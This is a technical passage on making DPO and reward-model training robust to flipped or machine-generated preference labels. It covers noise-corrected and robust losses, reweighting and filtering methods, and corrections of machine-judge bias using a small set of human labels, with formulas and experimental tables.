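The correction increases variance. Under the ordinary loss, a label for B and a label for A push the gap by amounts that differ by 1. Under the corrected loss, the amounts differ by $1/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the noise rate. This factor is 2.5 at a 30% noise rate, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%, and the variance of the pushes grows with its square. *Provably Robust DPO* proves that flipped labels multiply the bound on the generator's shortfall by the same factor.

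The corrected loss has a second problem when each pair has only one label, as in most preference datasets. The ordinary loss's gradient fades as the discriminator comes to agree with a label, but the corrected loss's gradient never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, or 0.75 at 30% noise. A flexible model can therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by widening the gap between the two texts' scores indefinitely, unless training stops early or something else constrains the model.

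In tests on film-review sentiment and on HH-RLHF, the corrected loss was more robust to flipped labels than plain DPO or training with softened labels.

### The noise rate has to be right, and so does the kind of noise

The corrected loss is sensitive to the label error rate the developer enters. If 62% of labels favour B, an assumed rate of 20% gives a 70% preference for B, the true rate of 30% gives 80%, and 35% gives 90%. At 38% or above, the gap between the two texts' scores grows without limit.

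Using the correct noise rate does not protect against one-sided errors. The rule that favours vivid prose 40% of the time can agree with people on 60% of pairs, which implies a noise rate of 40%. Correcting the 9,000 weak labels at that rate, and leaving the 1,000 human labels alone, gives a pooled preference for vivid prose of 8%, compared with 44% when the labels are mixed without correction. The correction assumes that random flips have hidden an even stronger preference for plain prose, so it infers a preference that nobody has.

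Wang and colleagues, who derived the formula for recovering the true gap from a noisy one, propose a loss that is easier to live with. It trains the model to predict the noisy label:

$$-\log\left[(1-e)\,\sigma(g) + e\,(1-\sigma(g))\right]$$

Here $g$ is the score of the labelled winner minus that of the loser. With unlimited data, this loss leads to the same preference as the corrected loss, but it cannot fall without limit. It also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. If the labelled winner scores 3 points below the loser, the ordinary loss pushes the scores towards the label with a strength of 0.95, while this loss pushes with a strength of 0.06 when $e$ is 30%.

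The proof that overestimating the noise rate does no harm with this loss assumes that people agree completely about every pair. If people split 80–20 and 30% of labels are flipped, assuming a rate of 40% again sends the gap to infinity, because at that rate at most 60% of labels could favour B, and 62% do.

Ignoring labels that the model strongly contradicts is also risky when human and weak labels are mixed. If 9,000 rule-made labels have already taught the model to favour padded summaries, a person's vote for a concise one looks like a mistake and may be ignored. The derivation allows a different noise rate $e$ for each example, so a developer can set it to zero for human labels and keep it high for weak ones.

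### Softer labels and worst cases

Conservative DPO replaces each label with a split vote:

$$(1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$$

At $e$ = 30%, the push towards the labelled winner stops once the model gives it a 70% chance, so no single label can create an extreme gap. This guards against overconfidence but does not undo the flips. On average it has the same effect as flipping another 30% of the labels at random, which would weaken the preference for B from 62% to 55%.

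Distributionally robust DPO has no fixed noise rate. It optimises against the least favourable data within some distance of the data observed. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that many versions also guard against unlikely prompts and answers, which makes them too cautious. Their own version takes the texts as given and doubts only the preference. If a judge puts the probability that B wins at $q$, and the generator already favours B, training uses

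$$q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$$

in place of $q$, where $\rho$ sets the amount of doubt. With $\rho = 0.04$, an estimate of 80% becomes 72%. An estimate of 55% drops below one half, and since the adjustment changes sign when the generator favours A, training settles on no preference at all. An estimate of 99% becomes 97%. The method therefore removes weak preferences that a judge may have imagined, but barely touches a judge that is confident and wrong. With plain "A" or "B" labels, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method reduces exactly to DPO. Kim and colleagues report that it handled flipped preferences in UltraFeedback better than DPO and earlier robust versions did.

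Dr. DPO, a robust version of DPO from 2024, gives a pair less weight when its label is unlikely according to the generator, so it relies more on labels that fit what the generator has learned so far.

Wang and colleagues compared these losses after randomly flipping labels, in addition to any noise already in the data. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred answers from a trained Llama 3.2 3B to those from the starting model.

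| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | 20% | 40% | Reddit, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr. DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

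Conservative DPO did no better than DPO overall, as expected from the calculation above. The other three methods kept most of their quality when 40% of the labels were flipped. They also gained almost 14 points or more on Reddit summaries with no added flips. Noise in the original labels may explain some of that gain, but these loss functions also change how far the generator moves from its starting point, which can raise the win rate by itself.

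A second test partly separates these explanations. When Wang and colleagues trained separate discriminators and used them to pick the best of 20 texts, the noise-corrected loss averaged 75.7% and the ordinary loss 75.5%, while their own loss reached 79.4%. Best-of-n selection ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so the correction had little to repair. Their own loss probably did better because it avoided fitting labels that strongly contradicted the discriminator's predictions.

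### Can training reveal which labels are wrong?

Confidence filtering drops doubtful labels before training. Three recent methods screen for them during training, without using a noise rate in the loss or any trusted labels.

The first method learns a weight for each pair. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026) builds on the fact that weighting labels shifts the learned gap by $\ln(g^+/g^-)$, where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the weights on labels for and against B. To get from a gap of 0.49 back to 1.39, labels for B would need 2.45 times the weight of labels for A. Nobody knows the right ratio in advance, so a small network computes each weight from the generator's scores for the two texts. After a trial training step with these weights, the method translates some prompts from English into Chinese and back, and checks whether the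 generator still prefers the same answers. It then adjusts the weighting network to make the preferences more consistent.

The researchers flipped labels at random and trained Llama 2 7B. The share of the total weight that still went to flipped labels can be calculated from the average weights they report. The last two columns give the share of 800 answers that GPT-5.1 judged better than plain DPO's, counting ties as not better.

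| Data | Labels flipped | Weight on flipped labels | Win rate, learned weights | Win rate, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 20% | 10% | 61.6% | 55.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 30% | 20% | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| Reddit summaries | 40% | 33% | 61.1% | 52.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 15% | 65.1% | 60.5% |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 24% | 74.0% | 60.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 39% | 40.6% | 41.4% |

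The network halved the influence of wrong labels in the easiest case and hardly reduced it in the hardest. The highest win rate came with a fairly modest reduction, so better filtering can't fully explain the method's wins. Even when the method won only 40.6% of its comparisons with DPO, it lost only about 17%.

Conservative DPO did badly in the same test. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, it beat plain DPO 14% of the time and lost to it 36% of the time.

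The consistency check only catches errors that change when the prompt is reworded. A generator that always ranks the longer answer higher will still do so after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back, because the answers haven't changed. The check would therefore favour these biased rankings because they are consistent.

The second method compares each label with the labels of similar texts. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, work with single texts labelled good or bad. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here it matches labels to the discriminator's predictions, and the cost of matching text $i$'s label with text $j$'s prediction is

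$$\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the two texts in a language model's representation, and the second measures how badly the prediction $\hat r_j$ fits the label $r_i$. The procedure matches only a share $\kappa$ of the data, ideally one minus the noise rate, and leaves out the labels that match worst. A "bad" label surrounded by similar texts with "good" labels matches poorly, so it usually drops out.

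With 20% of labels flipped, this lowered the discriminator's squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful answers. The best of 15 other noise-handling methods came close, at 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of the gain came from leaving data out. On HelpSteer, a version that dropped high-loss labels but ignored similarity between texts reached 0.065.

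A generator trained with the improved discriminator also became somewhat safer. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of responses that a model judge rated safe rose from 72.7% to 74.5% on one set of attempts to elicit harmful content, and from 21.7% to 26.8% on another.

Choosing $\kappa$ is hard when people disagree. Pan and colleagues estimate the noise rate with Cleanlab, a tool that flags probable labelling errors, and it flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. Two annotators disagree on a similar share of pairs (37%), so many of the flagged labels may be honest minority opinions rather than errors.

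They also acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble a systematic pattern. If a length rule marks nine of ten similar concise answers bad and a person marks the tenth good, the human label is the outlier, and the method would discard it first.

### When the flips depend on length

The third method tests how fragile each learned preference is. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, call it geometric anchoring. A pair's margin, $M_i$, is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. For each batch of pairs, the method finds the small change to the generator's parameters that lowers the average margin fastest. It then makes that change temporarily and measures how far each pair's margin falls:

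$$\Gamma_i = M_i(\theta) - M_i(\tilde\theta), \qquad \text{weight}_i = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma - \beta\,\Gamma_i)$$

$\theta$ are the current parameters, $\tilde\theta$ are the changed ones, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed settings. A pair whose margin falls sharply gets less weight. This weighting roughly doubles the time per training step.

Wrong labels tend to be the fragile ones, though the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the flipped pairs ended the first pass with 17% less weight on average, which reduced their share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%. Even in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs, 70% of the labels were right.

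Cho and colleagues also ran the most informative test of this group of methods. They trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on HH-RLHF with either random flips or flips that depended on the length of the answers and created a bias towards shorter ones. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, flips by length | Dr. DPO, random flips | Dr. DPO, flips by length | Anchoring, random flips | Anchoring, flips by length |
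|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

Randomly flipping 20% of the labels barely reduced plain DPO's accuracy, while flipping only 10% by length brought it close to chance. Dr. DPO still worked with 10% of labels flipped by length, but at 20% and above it did worse than plain DPO and ranked more than half the pairs wrongly. This is probably because Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that are unlikely under the generator. Once the generator starts to favour short answers, correct labels for longer answers lose weight, which strengthens the bias.

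Geometric anchoring declined more gradually, but at 40% it only matched plain DPO and was barely better than guessing. It delays the damage from a systematic error but does not prevent it. Small differences in the table mean little. Plain DPO did worse with 10% length-based flips than with 20%, which suggests that chance moves these scores by a few points.

*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the generator to reproduce the differences between a reward model's scores, instead of training it on the labels directly. A more pessimistic version adds a further KL penalty. The results were similar to DPO's on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The benefit depends on the reward model, which may have learned the same bias from the same labels.

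### Adding pairs to remove a bias

If the developer knows which feature the discriminator overrates, training on extra synthetic pairs can correct the bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate each feature, then compared people's choices between versions with and without the exaggeration to the discriminators' choices. Four discriminators trained on the same public preference collection disagreed with the majority of three people in 39.4% of cases.

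The training data explains part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it, and the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when only one was. Across the five features, the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with the discriminators' choices and −0.12 with people's.

To make corrective pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as vagueness or jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original label. That label is very likely to be right as long as the added feature really is a flaw, because the rejected answer had already lost without it. They then trained the discriminators further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data from becoming too unusual.

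Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often discriminators and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. People judged only 100 pairs per feature, so the result for length could be chance. The drops for vagueness and jargon are large, and are good evidence that weakly labelled pairs can bring a discriminator closer to people when the pairs target an error it makes.

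The treatment slightly increased disagreement on the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before the extra training, the discriminators had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so there was no excess to remove.

If 1,000 pairs differ in jargon and the answer with jargon won 544 of them, adding 88 pairs in which it loses would lower its share of wins to 50%. Adding 500 instead would lower it to 36% and give the discriminator a new bias against jargon. The right number to add depends on how much jargon people actually like, which the developer can only find out by asking them.

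## Can a few human labels correct many machine labels?

A developer can use a few human labels to estimate how a machine judge's choices differ from people's, then subtract that difference from the training loss. This works for systematic errors too, and the developer doesn't need to know in advance which features the machine overrates. But a small human sample gives an imprecise estimate of the difference, and adding machine labels doesn't make it more precise.

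### Testing the machine on pairs that people judged

This approach, prediction-powered training, adapts prediction-powered inference, a 2023 technique for estimating averages. Xia and colleagues trace the underlying idea to 1970s survey statistics.

In the earlier example, people favour vivid prose over plain prose 80% of the time and a rule does so 40% of the time. Let a machine judge take the rule's place, with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and 9,000 machine-labelled ones. Suppose the discriminator currently scores vivid prose one point higher. A label for vivid prose then gives a loss of 0.31 and a label for plain prose a loss of 1.31. The correction takes four steps:

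1. Compute the average loss on the 9,000 machine-labelled pairs, which is 0.91.
2. Have the machine label the 1,000 human-labelled pairs too, and compute the average loss there with its labels. This is also 0.91 if the machine behaves the same way on both sets.
3. Compute the average loss on the same 1,000 pairs with the human labels, which is 0.51.
4. Subtract the difference between steps 2 and 3, which is 0.40, from the loss in step 1. This leaves 0.51.

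In symbols, the corrected loss is

$$L = M_N - (M_n - H_n)$$

where $M_N$ is the machine-label loss on the $N$ new pairs, $M_n$ is the machine-label loss on the $n$ pairs that people judged, and $H_n$ is the human-label loss on those $n$ pairs.

Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 regardless of the labels. Training on the machine labels alone would therefore shrink the one-point gap, while training with the corrected loss widens it until the learned preference for vivid prose reaches 80%, compared with 44% under plain mixing.

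The machine labels cancel out exactly only if the machine chooses vivid prose at the same rate in both sets. Suppose the 1,000 pairs happen to contain some unusually good vivid passages, so people choose vivid prose in 81% of them and the machine in 42%. The machine's figure for the other 9,000 is still 40%, which suggests the sample was slightly too favourable to vivid prose. The corrected preference is 81 − (42 − 40) = 79%.

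The corrected loss is unbiased if the human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the same kinds of pairs as the machine-labelled ones, and the machine was not trained on their human labels. This means that, averaged over many possible samples, it equals the loss that human labels on every pair would give, however inaccurate the machine's labels are.

Pseudo-labels easily break the second condition. A discriminator fitted to 1,000 human labels will match most of them when it labels those pairs again, so the measured difference shrinks towards zero even though the discriminator still makes mistakes on new pairs. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* calls this double-dipping. In its image-generator experiments, the correction raised an automatic quality score by 0.20 when a separate model supplied the labels, but by only 0.05 when the generator labelled its own training pairs. A developer can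 avoid the problem by keeping some human labels out of the discriminator's training and measuring its errors on those.

The correction also shares a fault with the noise-corrected loss. The human and machine losses cancel when the labels for a pair agree, but when the labels disagree, the losses differ by exactly the score gap. The push towards the human's choice therefore never weakens, and the gap can grow without limit.

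### When people judged a different kind of text

Human comparisons often come from an old dataset, while the machine labels texts from the current generator. The machine's errors on the old texts may then differ from its errors on the new ones. Debiased DPO (DB-DPO), which Xia and colleagues released in February 2026 and revised in December, applies the correction to the DPO loss and reweights the human-labelled pairs. A pair of texts A and B gets the weight

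$$w = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(A)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{new}}(B)}{p_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

where $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{old}}$ are the probabilities of each text under the generators that wrote the machine-labelled and human-labelled sets. If both texts are of a kind twice as common in the new set, the pair counts four times.

The old generator's probabilities are usually unknown, so Xia and colleagues train a classifier to predict which set a pair came from. If the sets are the same size, a pair with a predicted 80% chance of being new gets a weight of 4. Weighting can't help with kinds of text that are missing from the human-labelled pairs.

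Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting generator falls short of the best one. Under their stronger assumptions, and leaving out constants, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w \rVert$$

Here $v$ measures how flexible the generator is, $\nu$ is the share of pairs on which machine and human labels differ, and the last factor is the error in the estimated weights. If $\nu$ is halved, half as many human labels are enough to keep the second term the same. But $\nu$ includes ordinary disagreement between people, so even an excellent machine labeller cannot bring it close to zero.

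To test the method, Xia and colleagues built a known bias into each machine judge. Trusted labels made up 20% of the data. The table shows how often the trained generator's text beat a comparison text, which came from the starting model for film reviews and from the dataset for the other two tasks.

| Task | The machine judge favours | Plain mixing | DB-DPO | Trusted labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
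| Positive film reviews | The first text listed | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Reddit summaries | Longer texts | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Texts it would be likely to write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

In every case, the correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to trusted labels. However, those trusted labels came from models rather than people. A sentiment model labelled the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the other two tasks, and the same models judged the results. When a GPT model that wasn't used in training judged them instead, DB-DPO beat mixing by 2.2 points on summaries and 1.6 on dialogue, though the dialogue result is within the margin of error.

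The share of trusted labels affected the results. On summaries, DB-DPO with 10% trusted labels scored 73.4%, slightly more than mixing did with 30% (72.5%). With 5%, about 740 pairs, it gained 2.4 points when judged by Haiku but 0.4 when judged by the GPT model. Reweighting added about half a point, less than the margin of error.

The experiments show that correcting machine labels works better than mixing them in uncorrected. They have no baseline trained on the trusted labels alone, so they do not show whether using the machine labels helps at all.

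### The same correction with real human labels

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* fills both gaps, though for images. It used 1,250 pairs labelled by people and 3,750 labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model whose labels matched people's on about 83% of pairs. The scores below come from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer, and differed by only 0.01 to 0.02 between repeated runs.

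| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Mixing in the machine labels made one generator slightly worse and the other slightly better. With the correction, the same labels helped about as much as 3,750 more human labels. The researchers had also used PickScore to choose the training pairs, but the correction still worked better than mixing when they chose the pairs at random.

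In a blind test, about 20 people compared images from different versions. Leaving out ties, they preferred the corrected version to the mixed one 57% of the time for visual quality and 54% of the time overall. They preferred the version trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one 54% of the time overall. The differences are small, and the test did not include the version trained on 1,250 human labels alone.

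On a second dataset, where Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on 93% of pairs, the correction made little difference to two of the three automatic scores, presumably because there was little bias to remove.

The correction also made larger pools of machine labels usable. With the human labels fixed at 1,250, plain mixing worked best with 8,800 machine-labelled pairs, while the corrected version kept improving up to 38,800. Both got worse with 98,800. The added pairs were lower in quality, and training on them did harm even with human labels, so machine labelling errors explain only part of the decline.

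### How many human labels can a correction save?

The correction subtracts one noisy average from another, so it can leave more noise than the human labels had on their own. A weight $\lambda$ controls how much the machine labels contribute:

$$L = H_n + \lambda\,(M_N - M_n)$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the full correction, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. The estimate is also unbiased for every value in between, because $M_N$ and $M_n$ are equal on average.

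The earlier model of votes on near-ties used $s = 2 \times \text{agreement} - 1$, where agreement is the share of pairs on which the machine matches the person. In that model, with unlimited machine labels, the full correction multiplies the variance of the human average by $2(1-s)$. The best weight is $\lambda = s$, which multiplies the variance by $1-s^2$. The table gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative without any machine labels.

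| Machine's agreement with people | Worth of 1,000 human labels, full correction | Worth of 1,000 human labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 625 | 1,042 |
| 70% | 833 | 1,190 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 1,333 |
| 80% | 1,250 | 1,563 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 2,778 |

Below 75% agreement, the full correction is worse than ignoring the machine's labels. Even with the best weight, a machine with 70% agreement adds the equivalent of 190 human labels, however many pairs it labels. If the developer knew that the machine's errors were random, 10,000 of its labels would add the equivalent of 1,600 human labels. The correction adds less because it also protects against systematic errors.

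The model assumes that the discriminator learns a single gap for all pairs. The saving comes from the machine predicting how people's choices vary from pair to pair, so a discriminator that already captures this variation would gain less.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar limit for evaluation, where the aim is to estimate how often a model's answers are good. If the machine judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, even with unlimited machine verdicts. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, and a slightly weaker version holds for graded ones.

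Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. The judge also gets 90 right and, in the best case, catches all ten of the model's errors. The judge's own ten errors must then fall on questions the model answered correctly, so it marks 20 answers as wrong, ten of which are correct. If $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, the best correction makes each human label worth $1/(1-r^2)$ human labels used alone, which is 1.8 in this example.

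In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on MT-Bench, machine labels reduced the number of human labels needed by less than the theory allows. They cut the number by more than half only when the strongest models available at the time judged much weaker ones.

The theorem concerns evaluation, not training, but it uses the same formula as the last column of the table, with $s$ in place of $r$. Halving the number of human comparisons would require a judge that agrees with people on about 85% of pairs. If two people agree on 72% of pairs, even a judge that always gives the majority's answer reaches at most 83%. By this rough calculation, such a judge would make 1,000 human labels as useful as at most 1,770, reducing the number of human labels needed by less than half.

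The best weight also has to come from somewhere. In practice, developers estimate it from the same few human labels. The inventors of this approach wrote that it always improves on using the human labels alone, but their proof applies only as the number of human labels grows without limit. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated the exact error for small samples and found that the correction can do worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, it helps only if the correlation between machine and human labels is above

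$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

This threshold is 0.2 with 27 human labels, 0.1 with 102 and 0.03 with 1,000. A machine well above the threshold still helps.

This result is also about estimation, here of a simple average. Mani and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to fitting a model, because the correction works there by making the average gradient less noisy. The threshold matters little for a developer who has several thousand human labels and uses one weight for the whole dataset. It matters more when the weight is re-estimated from small training batches, or separately for many kinds of text.

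### Leaving some of the bias in

*ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) starts from the same limit. It proves that any unbiased correction of this type has a variance of at least $S/n$, where $S$ is the part of the variation in human labels' effects on the model that cannot be predicted from the machine's labels for the same pairs. Adding more machine labels does not lower this minimum. The paper's method achieves a lower variance by correcting only part of the machine's bias.

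Let $B$ be the size of the machine's systematic error, measured as the difference between the average push of its labels and the average push of human labels. Let $a$ be the weight on the human correction, from 0 for taking the machine at its word to 1 for correcting it fully. With unlimited machine labels, the expected squared error of a training step is

$$(1-a)^2 B^2 + a^2\,\frac{S}{n}$$

The first term is the bias left in and the second is the noise that the correction adds. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives the best weight:

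$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

If $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 1$, then with $n = 100$ human labels, $S/n$ is also 0.01 and $a = 0.5$. The squared error is 0.005, half of what either full correction or no correction would give. With $n = 900$, $a$ rises to 0.9 and the error is 0.001, only slightly below the 0.0011 from full correction. Accepting some bias therefore helps mainly when human labels are scarce or the machine labels are nearly right.

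During training, $n$ is the number of human labels in the current batch, and the method keeps adjusting $a$. Frankel and colleagues estimate the quantities they need by splitting each batch of human labels in two. Chance errors in one half are independent of those in the other, so a difference between human and machine labels that appears in both halves is probably systematic.

Choosing the best compromise between noise and bias at each step separately can leave too much bias in the finished model. Noise from different batches partly averages out over a long run, but any remaining bias shifts the model in the same direction at every step. Frankel and colleagues describe a variant that gradually removes the bias but needs some extra memory.

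### Does it work better in practice?

In the main experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained only the final scoring layer of Llama 3.2 3B on a public collection of about 80,000 comparisons. They kept the original labels on 1% to 10% of the pairs and randomly flipped some of the others to imitate a machine judge. With 1% kept and 20% of the rest flipped, ABC-Align ranked 77% of test pairs correctly. An existing unbiased correction reached 70%, and training on the kept labels alone reached 64%.

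Random flips are the easy case. In a harder test, the researchers kept 5% of the labels, about 3,900, and had other models label the rest. Training on the kept labels alone gave 66%.

| Labeller's agreement with the original labels | Plain mixing | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

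In the third row, mixing did worse than using the kept labels alone. If the labeller's errors had been random, the mixture would have been equivalent to about 9,800 good labels under the pooling formula, well above 3,900. Systematic errors are a likely reason for the loss, and both corrections avoided it.

In the last row, the labeller was an untrained scoring layer that contained no information about preferences, yet ABC-Align still gained five points over the kept labels alone. It also did better with the 74% labeller than with the 82% one. Some of its advantage must therefore come from something other than preference information in the machine labels, perhaps smoother training or luck.

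A further test suggests that the tuning of the unbiased correction matters too. The correction reached 64% when it adjusted its weight during training, but 67% with the best fixed weight. ABC-Align reached 68% in the same test, so accepting bias may add only about one percentage point over a well-tuned unbiased correction.

Frankel and colleagues collected no new human labels. They describe the labels they kept as human, but people judged only some of the pairs in the collection, and language models labelled many of the others. ABC-Align also did best when they trained a generator with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and with reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where a program checked the answers. The closest they came to a test on people was a benchmark of visitors' choices between chatbots, where ABC-Align's discriminator scored 2.7 points higher than the unbiased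 correction.

### Where should the next human label go?

With the best weight, the remaining squared error is $B^2S/(nB^2+S)$. In the example with $B^2 = 0.01$ and $S = 1$, going from 100 to 200 human labels lowers it from 0.0050 to 0.0033, but going from 900 to 1,000 lowers it only from 0.0010 to 0.0009. If the machine's systematic error is a tenth as large, so that $B^2 = 0.0001$, another hundred labels barely lower the squared error. New human labels therefore help most for kinds of text where people have judged few pairs and the machine is systematically wrong.

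Developers can measure the machine's accuracy on each kind of pair before deciding which pairs people should label. Sending people only the pairs the machine is least confident about would miss its confident mistakes. Huang, Tu and colleagues (August 2026) measured accuracy this way in *VA-Judger*, for a discriminator that judges generated video with sound. Their easy pairs mostly came from two models of clearly different quality, and their hard pairs were two clips from the same model. In pilot studies of 200 pairs each, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones. They then had Gemini label the 4,390 easy pairs and people label all 9,146 hard ones.

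The 60% figure has a margin of error of about seven points, and some of the disagreement probably arises because people often disagree with one another about close pairs.

Huang and colleagues also needed written explanations for the hard pairs. Gemini wrote them, and the team kept only the 4,436 pairs for which Gemini chose the same clip as the person and scored it higher on every quality the person had named. This filter removes pairs on which Gemini and people disagree, where a human label adds the most. A final stage of reinforcement learning partly made up for this by rewarding the discriminator directly for matching people's choices.

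Sending every hard pair to people and no easy ones is more extreme than the correction formula justifies. Suppose the developer fully corrects the machine's loss on both kinds of pair, and the machine's errors on each kind are balanced. The noise in the correction is then smallest when the number of human labels per pair is proportional to the square root of the disagreement rate. With 40% disagreement on hard pairs and 20% on easy ones, a hard pair should be about 1.4 times as likely to go to a person. Leaving the easy pairs entirely to the machine also means that nobody would notice if its errors on 20% of them all favoured the same feature.

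A developer can combine routing and correction if they record each pair's chance of being sent to a person. If hard pairs have a one-in-two chance and easy pairs a one-in-twenty chance, each human-labelled hard pair should count twice in the correction and each easy one 20 times. Without these weights, errors on hard pairs would distort the correction for easy ones. The weighting requires every kind of pair to have some chance of being sent to a person, and very small chances create very large weights.

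Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out such chances for a fixed budget. Two AI models each guess the answer for every item, and the developer can buy the true answer, a cheaper human judgement of which guess is closer, or nothing. If a true answer costs five times as much as a judgement, the budget for 1,000 judgements could also pay for 200 true answers, or for 100 true answers and 500 judgements. Their method uses a small labelled sample to estimate how much each purchase would reduce the final error, then sets the chance of each option for each item.

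A developer always needs some true answers, because without them the estimate stays wrong however many cheaper judgements the developer buys. Whether the cheaper judgements are also worth buying depends on how much information they add for their price. Dong and colleagues tested this on the link between hedging words and politeness in online requests, using comparisons they derived from existing human scores. They estimated a statistic rather than training a generator, so the best split between true answers and cheaper judgements for preference training remains untested.
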